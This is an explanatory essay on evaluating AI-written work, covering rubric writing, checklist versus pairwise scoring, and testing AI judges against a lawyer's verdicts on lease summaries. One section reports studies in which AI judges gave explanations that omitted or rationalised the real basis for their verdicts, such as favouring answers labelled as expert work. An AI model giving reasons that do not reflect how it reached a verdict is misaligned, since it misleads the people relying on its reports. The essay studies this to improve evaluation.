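It is hard to decide when to write a rubric because people's standards change as they read answers, which Shankar and colleagues named "criteria drift" in 2024. Szymanski and colleagues found that experts, lay people and models all began to write criteria about features that happened to be in the answers they had just read. The researchers are unsure how much of this was progress. For example, one answer opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then wrote that an answer should say this right away. Her criterion may improve the rubric, or it may just describe one answer she liked.

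They therefore recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any output, as teachers are advised to do before marking students' work. Otherwise the criteria could come to reflect whatever the AI usually produces. The risk is greatest for a rubric author who can't tell what is missing. If every lease summary leaves out the conditions in the schedules, a manager who reads fifty of them will come to see that as normal. In the experiment, the models' later criteria mostly described what the answers already contained and did not address what was missing.

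But the experiment also supports Husain and Shankar's advice to read outputs first. One dietitian had ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting in advance, but added the paleo diet and carb cycling only after an answer recommended them. Listing every bad diet beforehand would have taken her hours, and she would never have needed most of the list.

The two sides are mostly talking about different criteria. An expert can state the requirements of the job in advance, but not the faults peculiar to one AI system. She is also less likely to lower those requirements once she has written them down. So the lawyer should list what any lease summary must contain before she looks at the AI's summaries, and add to the list as she reads. She should not delete an early criterion just because no summary meets it.

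Criteria written after reading one batch of summaries also need testing on another batch. If a new criterion catches faults only in the summaries that inspired it, it is probably too narrow. Whenever the rubric changes, the manager has to rescore the earlier summaries before comparing them with later ones.

### The lease rubric

Suppose the manager writes six criteria for one lease, each with a weight of 1. The lawyer adds two, each with a weight of 5, which Rubricon uses for critical requirements. A summary's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all eight. Summary A is the short one that omits the payment condition. Summary B is longer and clumsier.

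| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits on one page | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Names the tenant | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| States the current rent | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| States the date on which the lease ends | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Gives a clause number for every date and sum | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Explains every legal term it uses | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| States that the tenant may leave in year five only if it has paid every sum due | 5 | Fail | Pass |
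| States that only the original tenant has the right to leave early | 5 | Fail | Pass |

On the manager's six criteria, summary A scores 6/6 and summary B scores 4/6. On the full rubric, A scores 6/16 and B scores 14/16. The manager applied her own criteria correctly but still chose the wrong summary.

The ranking depends on the weights as well as the extra criteria. If the lawyer's two criteria had a weight of 1 each, both summaries would score 6/8, or 75%. B leads at any weight above 1, so ranking these two doesn't require an exact weight.

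The weight matters more if the manager is deciding whether a summary is safe to use. A summary that met every criterion except the payment condition would score 11/16, or 69%, which might look acceptable. But a summary without this condition is unusable, and no weight fully captures that rule. It is simpler to mark the lawyer's two criteria as required and reject any summary that fails either, whatever its total.

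### Dividing the work

The evidence favours having an expert supply the substance and a model do much of the writing. Patel and colleagues had a model turn each instructor's solution into a checklist. The three graders, who had already written their own rubrics, rated the model's rubrics for all ten assignments acceptable or mainly acceptable. The AI judge scored within ten points of a grader 40% of the time, not far below the 47% rate between two graders. A model seems to write a much better rubric from an expert's answer than from the question alone, though the business cases and RubricBench differ too much to compare directly.

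*XpertBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, similarly had a model draft the rubric and experts correct it. This should save time, because correcting a list is quicker than writing one. But a draft can narrow the expert's thinking, as outputs can. A lawyer who is handed 15 sensible criteria will fix their wording and may not think of a sixteenth. No study has compared experts who saw a draft first with experts who made their own notes first. But the lawyer could spend just ten minutes making notes before seeing the model's draft, then add whatever the draft lacks.

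The manager writes the criteria on length, layout and plain language that the dietitians forgot at first. She can also split criteria that test two things, remove duplicates and check that an ideal summary would get full marks. If she can't tell from the wording alone whether a summary passes one of the lawyer's criteria, she should ask the lawyer for clearer wording.

The expert time needed depends mainly on the number of separate rubrics. HealthBench needed 262 physicians because each of its 5,000 conversations had its own criteria. The experts in Szymanski and colleagues' experiment spent about 25 minutes on each task, including reading three short answers. At that rate, writing separate rubrics for 300 leases would take 125 hours, not counting the time to read the leases. In that time, the lawyer could have written many of the summaries herself.

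A cheaper plan is to have the lawyer write one general rubric for all the leases and specific criteria for only a dozen of them, chosen to include the awkward ones. At the same rate, the specific criteria would take five hours plus reading time. The manager can apply them herself, and reuse them whenever she changes the AI's instructions or tries another system. She can use them to measure how well a system handles those twelve leases. For the rest she has only the general criterion, "States every condition on the tenant's right to leave early", which she still needs a lawyer to apply.

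## Scoring by checklist or by side-by-side comparison

The manager can now score summaries of a dozen leases against the lawyer's specific criteria. She could also compare two summaries of the same lease side by side and pick the better one without a checklist. The two methods require different knowledge, and the results of testing them seem at first to conflict.

### What the rater has to know

With a checklist, the manager marks each criterion and adds up the weights, as with the lease rubric. She needs no legal knowledge as long as the lawyer has written the expected facts into the criteria.

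Pairwise comparison lets her judge summaries without saying what makes one good, but she still has to know which version is better. Without criteria, she may well mistake an extra sentence about the payment condition for clutter.

### Turning comparisons into a ranking

Evaluators usually turn comparisons into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a strength $\theta$ and assumes that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability

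$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

A program then finds the strengths that make the actual results most likely.

Suppose the manager tries three versions of her instructions, A, B and C, on 15 leases and compares the summaries two at a time. B beats A on 10 leases, C beats B on 10, and C beats A on 12. Strengths of −0.69 for A, 0 for B and 0.69 for C fit these results exactly. A gap of 0.69 means odds of 2 to 1, or 10 wins in 15. C is two gaps above A, so its odds of beating A are 2 × 2 to 1, or 12 wins in 15. The program could therefore have placed C above A even if the manager had never compared them.

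A ranking doesn't require every possible pair. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 sets of comparisons and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Each comparison covers two items, so ranking 40 outputs would take about 200 comparisons out of 780 possible pairs.

The strengths are only relative. If all three versions of the instructions leave out the payment condition, one of them will still come first.

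### JudgmentBench

JudgmentBench (May 2026) is the most direct test of the two methods on professional work. Yang and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience to judge AI answers to the 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers. Each prompt asked for one level of work (excellent, good or intermediate) across six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level and either scored all three with the expert rubric or compared them in pairs. The study tested which method would put the levels in the intended order.

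| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For each task, the rank correlation is 1 if the three levels come out in the intended order and 0.5 if two neighbouring levels change places. Side-by-side comparison scored far higher than the checklist on this measure and took less than half the time.

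However, a correlation of 0.908 doesn't mean that a lawyer could nearly always pick the better answer. Individual lawyers did so two-thirds of the time, when tossing a coin would succeed half the time. The pooled result is better because about 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task. If each has an independent 66.9% chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=9}^{17} \binom{17}{k}\, 0.669^k \, 0.331^{17-k} \approx 0.93$$

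The manager can't hire 17 lawyers, so for her the 66.9% is the more relevant figure.

Pooling helped the rubric scores much less. Averaging cancels errors that differ from one rater to the next, but it can't correct a fault in the criteria they all use. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, both answers received the same points about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of the rubrics, the criteria that matched any of the six qualities were mostly about completeness. An answer that covered the same points with better judgement may therefore have scored little higher.

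### Objections to the result

The better answers were also longer, so picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the pairs. To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again after Claude had rewritten each weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one, which stayed the same. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

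A simple model separates the effect of length, $L$, from everything else, $Q$. It assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance. With answers of equal length, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent one about 57% of the time. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, since a longer legal answer can contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have improved the weaker answers.

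If the lawyers were mistaken, though, pooling their votes would make the result less accurate. With each lawyer 43.7% likely to choose the excellent answer, a majority of 17 would choose it about 30% of the time.

Nagl (2026) raises two further objections in *SoK*, an October survey of research on grading legal answers. The first is that the quality levels came from prompts that varied every dimension of quality together, so an excellent answer was meant to be better in all respects. Real answers differ in which issues they address, and rubrics are good at capturing that. The second is that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, so improved rubrics might have performed much better. Nagl works on rubric-based grading and acknowledges that this may bias him towards it.

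Yang and colleagues have some evidence on the first objection. They generated answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others, and had GPT-5.4 judge them. It favoured the answer with the higher average level in 58% of comparisons and 45% of rubric scorings. No lawyers judged these mixed answers, so the objection remains unanswered for human raters.

Another experiment had the opposite result. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) reports a test on 136 length-matched pairs of feedback on student essays. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts' preferences on 91.9% of the pairs when it used detailed rubric items and on 78.7% when it compared the two pieces directly. Rubrics can therefore beat direct comparison, at least for an AI judge, when the criteria are detailed and the two pieces are similar in length.

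For the manager, the most important limit of JudgmentBench is that every rater was a lawyer, so it doesn't show that lay people can compare legal work. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience favoured the higher level 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. This is weak evidence that comparison takes little expertise, because the answers intended to be better were almost always longer, and the senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length.

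Non-specialists can judge texts well by comparing them when the quality being judged is visible to them. In *Crowdsourced comparative judgement for evaluating learner texts* (2025), judges from an online crowdsourcing platform compared texts by language learners to measure writing proficiency, and their results were nearly as reliable and valid as those of linguists. Any fluent reader can see clumsy grammar, but many wouldn't notice that a lease is missing a condition.

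### Putting the expertise into the criteria

Much stronger evidence for checklists comes from *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark released in November (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026). Professionals created 200 tasks for it, based on files such as blueprints, X-rays and commercial leases. For each task, an expert spent three to eight hours assembling the files, doing the work and writing a rubric. The rubrics average about 71 criteria, each stating a value or feature that the finished work must contain.

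The AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, was given the request, the finished work and the rubric, but none of the source files. To check the judge's grading, three experts with access to the source files independently graded one piece of work for each of 50 tasks. The judge agreed with the experts on 96.2% of verdicts, and the experts agreed with one another on 99.8%.

Singh and colleagues tested the AI judge only on criteria with a weight of 3 or more out of 5, about half of the total. They also removed redundant checks that good work had passed, to balance passes and fails. The balance makes the result more convincing, because a judge that passed everything would have done badly. But agreement might differ on the minor criteria they left out. Even on the criteria they kept, the AI judge passed 7.1% of those that most of the experts had failed.

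The results were very different when experts judged whole pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, had experts compare unlabeled work by AI and by a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Both studies calculated agreement the same way, except that GDPval also allowed ties and counted them as halfway between the two preferences.

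| | MKA | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| What the rater decides | Whether the work meets a stated criterion | Which piece of work is better |
| Experts with one another | 99.8% | 71% |
| AI judge with experts | 96.2% | 66% |

GDPval's experts had to decide what mattered in each piece of work and how to weigh accuracy against style or layout, and they often disagreed. In MKA, the rubric's writer had already made those decisions, so the scorer only had to look for what each criterion described. Writing the criteria took the expertise that scoring would otherwise have needed, which is why a judge without the source files could come so close to experts who had them.

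The studies also differ in their tasks and AI models, so the scoring method may not explain the whole gap. Two closer comparisons support the view that it explains some of it. In *RubricsTree* (2026), replacing broad principles for health advice with yes-or-no checks raised an automated evaluator's kappa with medical experts from 0.43 to 0.79. Nagl cites a German law exam on which graders with a point scheme differed by 2.94 points, compared with 5.25 for graders without one.

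A rubric has this effect only if its criteria leave the scorer little to decide. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes experts who scored business ideas for qualities such as innovativeness. Their rubric had a written description for every score, but they still applied different assumptions and thresholds.

Writing the criteria still takes a lot of expert time, but it only has to be done once. Scoring four leading AI models on MKA took about 57,000 verdicts, and no expert had to make any of them. The manager saves expert time in the same way whenever she reuses the criteria for her twelve leases.

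### When everyone agrees and the criteria are wrong

The 99.8% agreement shows that the scoring is reliable, but not that it is valid. If the lawyer forgot to write a criterion about the payment condition, three lawyers and an AI judge could agree on every verdict and still give full marks to a summary that omits that condition.

Nagl describes a Polish study in which an AI judge gave high marks to work that experts had failed. The AI judge scored three AI-written judgments from the exam for Poland's public-procurement appeals board. Even with the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave the judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three cases can't show how common this is, and the AI judge may have misapplied the criteria. But passes on many minor criteria can easily outweigh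 one fatal mistake, which is the reason to make the lawyer's criteria required.

A precise criterion can also reject good work. If the lawyer's criterion gives a clause one meaning, a summary that adopts another defensible reading will fail. Nagl found no study that tested whether automatic graders of legal answers give credit for such alternatives.

In measurement research, a test has content validity if it covers everything it should. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) recommends applying this idea to rubrics, and cites a 1975 method in which a panel of experts judges whether each item is essential. This method is good for finding criteria that don't belong. To find missing ones, the manager should ask a second lawyer to list the essential points before seeing the first lawyer's rubric.

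### Choosing a method or combining them

The choice depends first on the decision the manager has to make. If she needs to know whether a summary is safe to use, she needs a checklist, because the better of two summaries may still not be good enough. If she is choosing between two versions of her instructions, she only needs a ranking, and comparison is a reasonable way to get one.

The choice of method also depends on who can see the difference between outputs. When the difference is a legal one and no specific criteria exist, a lawyer has to judge the outputs, whether by checklist or by side-by-side comparison.

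| What the manager wants to judge | Method | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a summary contains facts the lawyer has specified | Checklist | The manager |
| Which version is clearer or more useful | Comparison | The manager and her colleagues |
| Which version is legally sounder, with no specific criteria | Comparison | A lawyer |
| Whether a summary covers every condition, with no specific criteria | Checklist | A lawyer with the lease |

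The manager will often do best to start with the checklist, rejecting every summary that fails one of the lawyer's required criteria, and then compare the rest for clarity. That way, the short summary that omits the payment condition can't win just by being easier to read. She should hide which version of the instructions produced each summary, and try to compare summaries of similar length.

If she also wants to know how good the winner is, she can add a summary written by the lawyer to the comparison, much as GDPval used a professional's work. If her colleagues prefer the AI's summary about half the time, it is about as clear and useful to them as the lawyer's, but their preference doesn't show whether it is legally complete.

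Comparisons can also improve the checklist. The manager can give the lawyer two summaries that pass every criterion and ask which is better and why. If the lawyer prefers one because it explains how the tenant must serve notice, the checklist probably needs a criterion about notice. *Open Rubric System* (2026) cites earlier research in which comparing pairs of AI answers showed more clearly what distinguishes good answers than examining them one at a time did.

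The lawyer needs enough time for each comparison. Lawyers in JudgmentBench took a median of two minutes, but their instructions allowed them to skim long documents, and Yang and colleagues suspect that some of the speed came from shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer. Two minutes is too short to check a long lease for missing conditions. The manager will learn more from a few careful comparisons made with the lease open than from thirty quick ones.

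Combining the methods doesn't always help. Nagl cites a study in which GPT-5 graded answers to four American law-school exams. Its grades closely tracked the professors' when it scored answers with their rubrics, and having it compare answers in pairs with the same rubrics brought no improvement. If the lawyer's criteria already separate good summaries from bad ones, the manager can skip the comparisons.

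## Using an AI judge and checking it against expert verdicts

The lawyer's specific criteria cover only a dozen leases. For the other 288 summaries, the manager has one general criterion, "States every condition on the tenant's right to leave early", and she can't apply it herself. An AI judge could cheaply compare each summary with its lease and decide whether a condition is missing. The judge in MKA agreed with experts on 96% of verdicts, but its criteria already contained the facts to look for. Here the judge would have to find the conditions in the lease, which is legal work, so the manager needs to know how well it does that before she relies on it.

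### Testing the judge

The lawyer first reads a random sample of summaries with the leases open, passes or fails each one, and writes down why. Husain's guide to this procedure, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (hamel.dev), calls for reasons that a new employee could understand, because these reasons will later serve as examples in the AI judge's instructions. The lawyer should also record her verdict before she sees the AI judge's. Otherwise its explanations might sway her and inflate the agreement between them.

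The manager then splits the lawyer's verdicts at random into a tuning set and a test set. She gives the judge the rubric and a few verdicts from the tuning set with the lawyer's reasons, runs it on the rest of that set, and rewrites its instructions where it disagrees with the lawyer. When she has finished, she runs the judge once on the test set. The tuning cases can't serve as the test because she rewrote the instructions to fit them. Husain's instructions, copied on the site SkillsMP, use about 15% of the verdicts as examples, 45% for tuning and 40% for the final test.

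Suppose the lawyer judges 120 summaries and the manager keeps 60 for the test:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer passes | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Lawyer rejects | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 46 | 14 | 60 |

The judge and the lawyer agree on 50 of the 60 summaries, or 83%, but the manager should report the judge's accuracy on good and bad summaries separately. The judge accepts 38 of the 40 good summaries (95%, its sensitivity) and rejects 12 of the 20 bad ones (60%, its specificity). The other eight bad summaries are false passes.

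An AI judge can agree with people on most items and still miss most of the faulty ones. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested AI models as checkers of BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be grammatical and the other not. The AI checkers agreed with a majority of human judges on about 94–95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. Yet they found 9–20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%. Only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so missing most of them hardly affected the agreement rate.

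Two judges can also have similar agreement rates but make opposite mistakes. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of financial language models, a person labelled answers without seeing the verdicts of two AI judges. DeepSeek agreed with the person 91.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed 90.0%. But DeepSeek tended to reject answers the person accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers the person rejected. The manager would want the stricter judge, because she would only have to check a wrongly rejected summary again, but she could lose a tenant over a wrongly accepted one.

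### Correcting the pass rate

The manager now runs the judge on all 300 summaries, and it passes 80% of them. Some of those are bad, and some of the rejected ones are good. Let $\theta$ be the true share of good summaries, $q_1$ the share of good ones that the judge accepts, and $q_0$ the share of bad ones that it rejects. The judge's pass rate $p$ is then

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

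Solving for $\theta$ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.80 + 0.60 - 1}{0.95 + 0.60 - 1} \approx 0.73$$

So about 218 of the 300 summaries are good and 82 are bad. The judge passes 207 of the good ones and 33 of the bad ones. Roughly one in seven of the summaries it passes is therefore faulty, though the manager can't use the formula to identify which ones.

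The denominator, called Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates good work from bad. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. The manager's judge has a J of 0.55, but other judges can have a much lower one. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge a small model's reasoning on multiple-choice law questions. Mistral Large accepted 86% of the correct answers but rejected only 28% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.14. It passed 72% of the answers, though only 33% were correct.

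The manager's 73% is also less certain than it looks, because the judge's 60% rejection rate comes from only 20 bad summaries. With 12 of 20 rejected, the judge's true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The formula gives a pass rate of 56% at the low end of that range and 79% at the high end.

The acceptance rate and the judge's overall pass rate are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give a standard error that includes all three sources of uncertainty:

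$$SE = \frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of summaries the judge scored, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good summaries in the test. With $n = 300$, $m_0 = 20$ and $m_1 = 40$, the standard error is 0.082, so the true pass rate could be from 57% to 89%. More bad summaries in the test would narrow the range, and Husain recommends collecting 30 to 50 of each kind even when bad ones are rare. The manager shouldn't look for bad summaries among the judge's rejections, though, because that would make the judge seem better at catching bad work than it is.

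A simpler estimate uses only the lawyer's verdicts. The lawyer passed 40 of the 60 randomly chosen test summaries, or 67%, which gives a range of 55% to 79%. That is narrower than the corrected range. Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate an AI judge must be for the correction to give a better estimate than the experts' verdicts alone. They tested seven judges against people's votes between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly weak model, met the threshold.

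*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) objects that researchers usually throw away the expert ratings after validating a judge. A method called PPI++, which Fiedler also tested, keeps them. It starts from the expert's pass rate and uses the judge to adjust for an unusually good or bad sample. The judge passed 77% of the 60 summaries the lawyer rated and 80% of all 300, so her sample was probably slightly worse than average. The adjustment raises the estimated pass rate from her 67% to about 69% and cuts the margin of error from 12 points to about 10.

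That is a small gain for a lot of work. If the lawyer needs 20 minutes for each summary, 120 verdicts take 40 hours, and checking all 300 summaries would take her 100 hours. A validated judge makes more sense for thousands of leases, or when the manager wants to compare many versions of her instructions. Even with 300 leases, a judge is useful for sorting, because in the example about 82% of the summaries it rejects are bad, compared with 14% of those it passes.

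### Planning a few hours of a lawyer's time

With ten hours of the lawyer's time, the manager can have 30 summaries checked. Even if the lawyer finds no serious errors in those 30, they could still be fairly common among all the summaries. If 10% of all summaries had one, there would be about a 4% chance that 30 random ones included none. In general, after $n$ clean cases, the error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

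| Lawyer's time | Summaries checked | Error rate still possible if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 15 | 20% |
| 10 hours | 30 | 10% |
| 20 hours | 60 | 5% |
| 50 hours | 150 | 2% |

For 300 leases, a 10% limit means that up to 30 summaries could contain a serious error. Halving the limit takes twice as many hours. If the lawyer finds one serious error in 30, the limit rises to about 15%. After the manager changes the AI's instructions to prevent that error, she needs a fresh sample, because the old one was produced with the previous instructions.

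She can get more from the same ten hours by again sampling only the roughly 75 leases with a break clause. If 30 summaries from that group are clean, she can estimate that at most about seven leases have summaries that omit conditions on the right to leave early, instead of at most 30. She would learn nothing about other kinds of error in the remaining 225.

Only the lawyer's checks count towards these limits, even if 30 summaries look fine to the manager or the AI judge has passed 240.

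The manager and the lawyer might sensibly spend the first of the ten hours agreeing on what counts as serious. The lawyer could then spend three hours checking whether the judge's complaints are real in nine summaries it rejected. The lawyer could spend the remaining six hours on 18 random summaries that the judge passed, all from leases with a break clause. If one in seven such summaries is faulty, the 18 have a better than 90% chance of including at least one. Eighteen summaries are too few to measure the judge's error rates, but they would probably expose a judge that often misses conditions.

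Running a second AI judge can help find doubtful cases. The two judges in *Damage Predicts Recovery* disagreed on only 252 of 3,000 answers. The human labeller read all of those and an equal number on which the judges agreed, then weighted the two groups by their share of all the answers. The lawyer could do the same on a smaller scale. She should still read some of the cases on which the judges agree, since both may have overlooked the same schedule.

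### AI judges in specialist fields

An early comparison of AI judges with specialists used GPT-4, which is long obsolete. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two AI answers to each of 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 and ten lay people per field chose between the same pairs of answers.

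| Share of identical choices | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with experts, when told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |

Guessing would match an expert 50% of the time. Disagreement among the experts explains only part of GPT-4's shortfall. The ceiling formula used earlier for political texts implies that an ideal judge could have matched an expert up to about 85% of the time in dietetics and 83% in mental health.

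GPT-4 agreed with lay people more than with experts. Judging by its explanations, one reason may be that it often praised answers for being detailed, while the experts wanted short ones that a client could follow. One psychologist also called an answer harmful for telling someone what condition they probably had on the basis of a few vague symptoms, but GPT-4 didn't flag problems of this kind. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that models' judgments resemble lay people's because the ratings used to train them come mostly from lay people.

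A year later, the results for medicine looked better. For *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers that GPT-4, Llama 3.1 or other physicians had written to patients' questions. They judged whether each answer was correct and relevant, and whether it told the patient about risks. Half the time they rated the answer as a whole, and the other half sentence by sentence. GPT-4o then rated answers using both sets of instructions.

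Rating single sentences raised the physicians' agreement on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.90, measured by a statistic related to kappa, but lowered their agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.30. The more detailed instructions didn't consistently bring GPT-4o closer to the physicians' ratings. On a three-point scale, they improved its agreement with the physicians on correctness but reduced it on relevance. When Bologna and colleagues reduced the ratings to pass or fail, the detailed instructions lowered agreement on all three qualities.

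Even so, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as they agreed with one another. But the physicians considered nearly everything correct, and the agreement statistic doesn't adjust for how common each verdict is, so a judge that called every answer correct would also have scored well.

The manager should pay most attention to the ratings for risks, since a missing warning is like a missing lease condition. The physicians agreed poorly with one another on these ratings, with scores between 0.24 and 0.43. Bologna and colleagues think this is because a rater has to work out what the answer should have said. They also found that rating three sentences per answer gave nearly the same results as rating six, at about half the cost. That shortcut won't help the manager, because checking only some of a summary's sentences can't show what the summary leaves out.

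### Near-experts and deep experts

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines how depth of expertise affects a person's agreement with an AI judge. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored long AI-written reports on computer science. Experts ranked the same kind of report under two conditions. In the near-expert condition, four computer scientists chose questions in or close to their own area from an existing list. In the deep-expert condition, the same four and a mathematician wrote questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research.

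| Agreement with the AI judge | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Which report is better overall | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Which report has fewer irrelevant paragraphs | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Whose claims have better support from their citations | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge can stand in for a general researcher but not for someone with deep knowledge of the question. Near-experts agreed with the judge about 8 points more than deep experts did overall, but this gap is weak evidence for the conclusion. It comes from 60 comparisons by near-experts and 75 by deep experts, so its margin of error is about 16 points. The questions also differed between the two conditions, and deep experts agreed with the judge more than near-experts did on relevance.

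A follow-up gave clearer results. The experts reviewed 151 cases in which they and the judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, along with any reasons the judge had given. In both conditions, they kept their own answer about 15–17% of the time. In the other cases, near-experts were more likely to adopt the judge's answer, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference a matter of opinion.

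AI judges sometimes agree more with experts than with less expert people. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had linguistics students and a senior researcher classify the opinions and feelings expressed in TED talks. The AI models' labels matched the senior researcher's best, while the students didn't agree well with one another. The students were applying a difficult theory they had learned in one semester, so their labels may have been too inconsistent for any judge to match.

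### When the judge's reasons are convincing

The near-experts who changed their minds weren't necessarily wrong. Hwang and colleagues think the judge's reasons sometimes cleared up details the near-experts had been unsure about. But the manager knows much less about leases than the near-experts knew about computer science, and she can't tell a reason that clears something up from one that only sounds right. In the diagnosis experiment from Columbia, an AI's explanations helped lay people when the AI was right and hurt them more when it was wrong. But studies conflict on how explanations affect people's reliance on AI advice, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

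A judge's stated reasons may also have little to do with its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that AI judges preferred answers labelled as the work of an expert, but their explanations often didn't mention the label. Kumar (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave judges cues, some of them false or meaningless, about which of several summaries was better, and found that the explanations shifted to fit the cues. Making the judges set out their evidence before scoring reduced this problem considerably.

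The manager can use the same order by having the judge list every condition it finds in the lease, with clause numbers, and compare the list with the summary before giving a verdict. This makes its rejections fairly easy to check. If the judge reports that the summary omits a payment condition in a schedule, she can open the schedule and look for it. But if the judge passes a summary because "all conditions are included", she has nothing to look up. A persuasive reason should therefore count for more when the judge rejects a summary than when it passes one.

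She can also measure how much the AI judge's reasons sway her. She can assess 20 of the lawyer's test summaries on her own and another 20 with the judge's reasons, then compare how many bad ones she accepts in each set. If she accepts more with the reasons, she should stop reading the judge's reasons for passes and leave the summaries it passes to the lawyer's spot checks.

### When to test the judge again

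The test results apply to one version of the judge, with one set of instructions, scoring one kind of work. A new version can behave very differently. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), different versions of AI reviewers decided whether to accept the same research papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points from an earlier to a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 between two versions of Gemini. Rerunning a single version changed at most five verdicts.

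Newer versions of an AI judge aren't reliably stricter or more accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in AI essay scoring and found that the judges' strictness shifted in all five. Agreement with human raters rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6.

Retesting after such a change takes very little work because the lawyer's verdicts on the old summaries can be reused. The manager runs the new judge on the same 60 test summaries and recalculates its two rates. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends rescoring a small fixed set like this regularly, since a developer may update a model without telling its users. If the pass rate for new summaries drops while the results on the fixed set stay the same, the drop is probably due to a change in the summaries rather than in the judge.

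Her next step depends on how the judge has changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) advises adjusting the scores only if they have all moved up or down together. If the new judge ranks the work differently, she has to rescore the old summaries before comparing them with new ones. If it no longer separates good summaries from bad, she shouldn't use it. If she rewrites the judge's instructions to fix its mistakes on the 60 test cases, she has used those cases for tuning and needs new ones for the next test.

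A change in the output being judged takes more effort to handle, because the old expert verdicts may no longer apply. On Fiedler's biology questions, the judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Gemma was about five points more accurate than Qwen, but it appeared 33 points less accurate when Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the rates measured on Qwen.

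The manager therefore needs new verdicts from the lawyer if she switches to a different AI to write the summaries or takes on a kind of lease not in the original sample. Thirty verdicts would take ten hours and might include only ten bad summaries, too few to measure precisely how often the judge now rejects bad ones. But if the judge passes nine of those ten, she knows enough to stop relying on it for that kind of lease.

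## Checking work one cannot assess directly

Even a tested AI judge passes some bad summaries, and the lawyer can't read every summary. The manager can add other checks that require little or no legal knowledge. She can't tell whether a summary is right, so most of these checks rely on questions she can answer, such as whether two figures match.

### Checks that need little knowledge of the field

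| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
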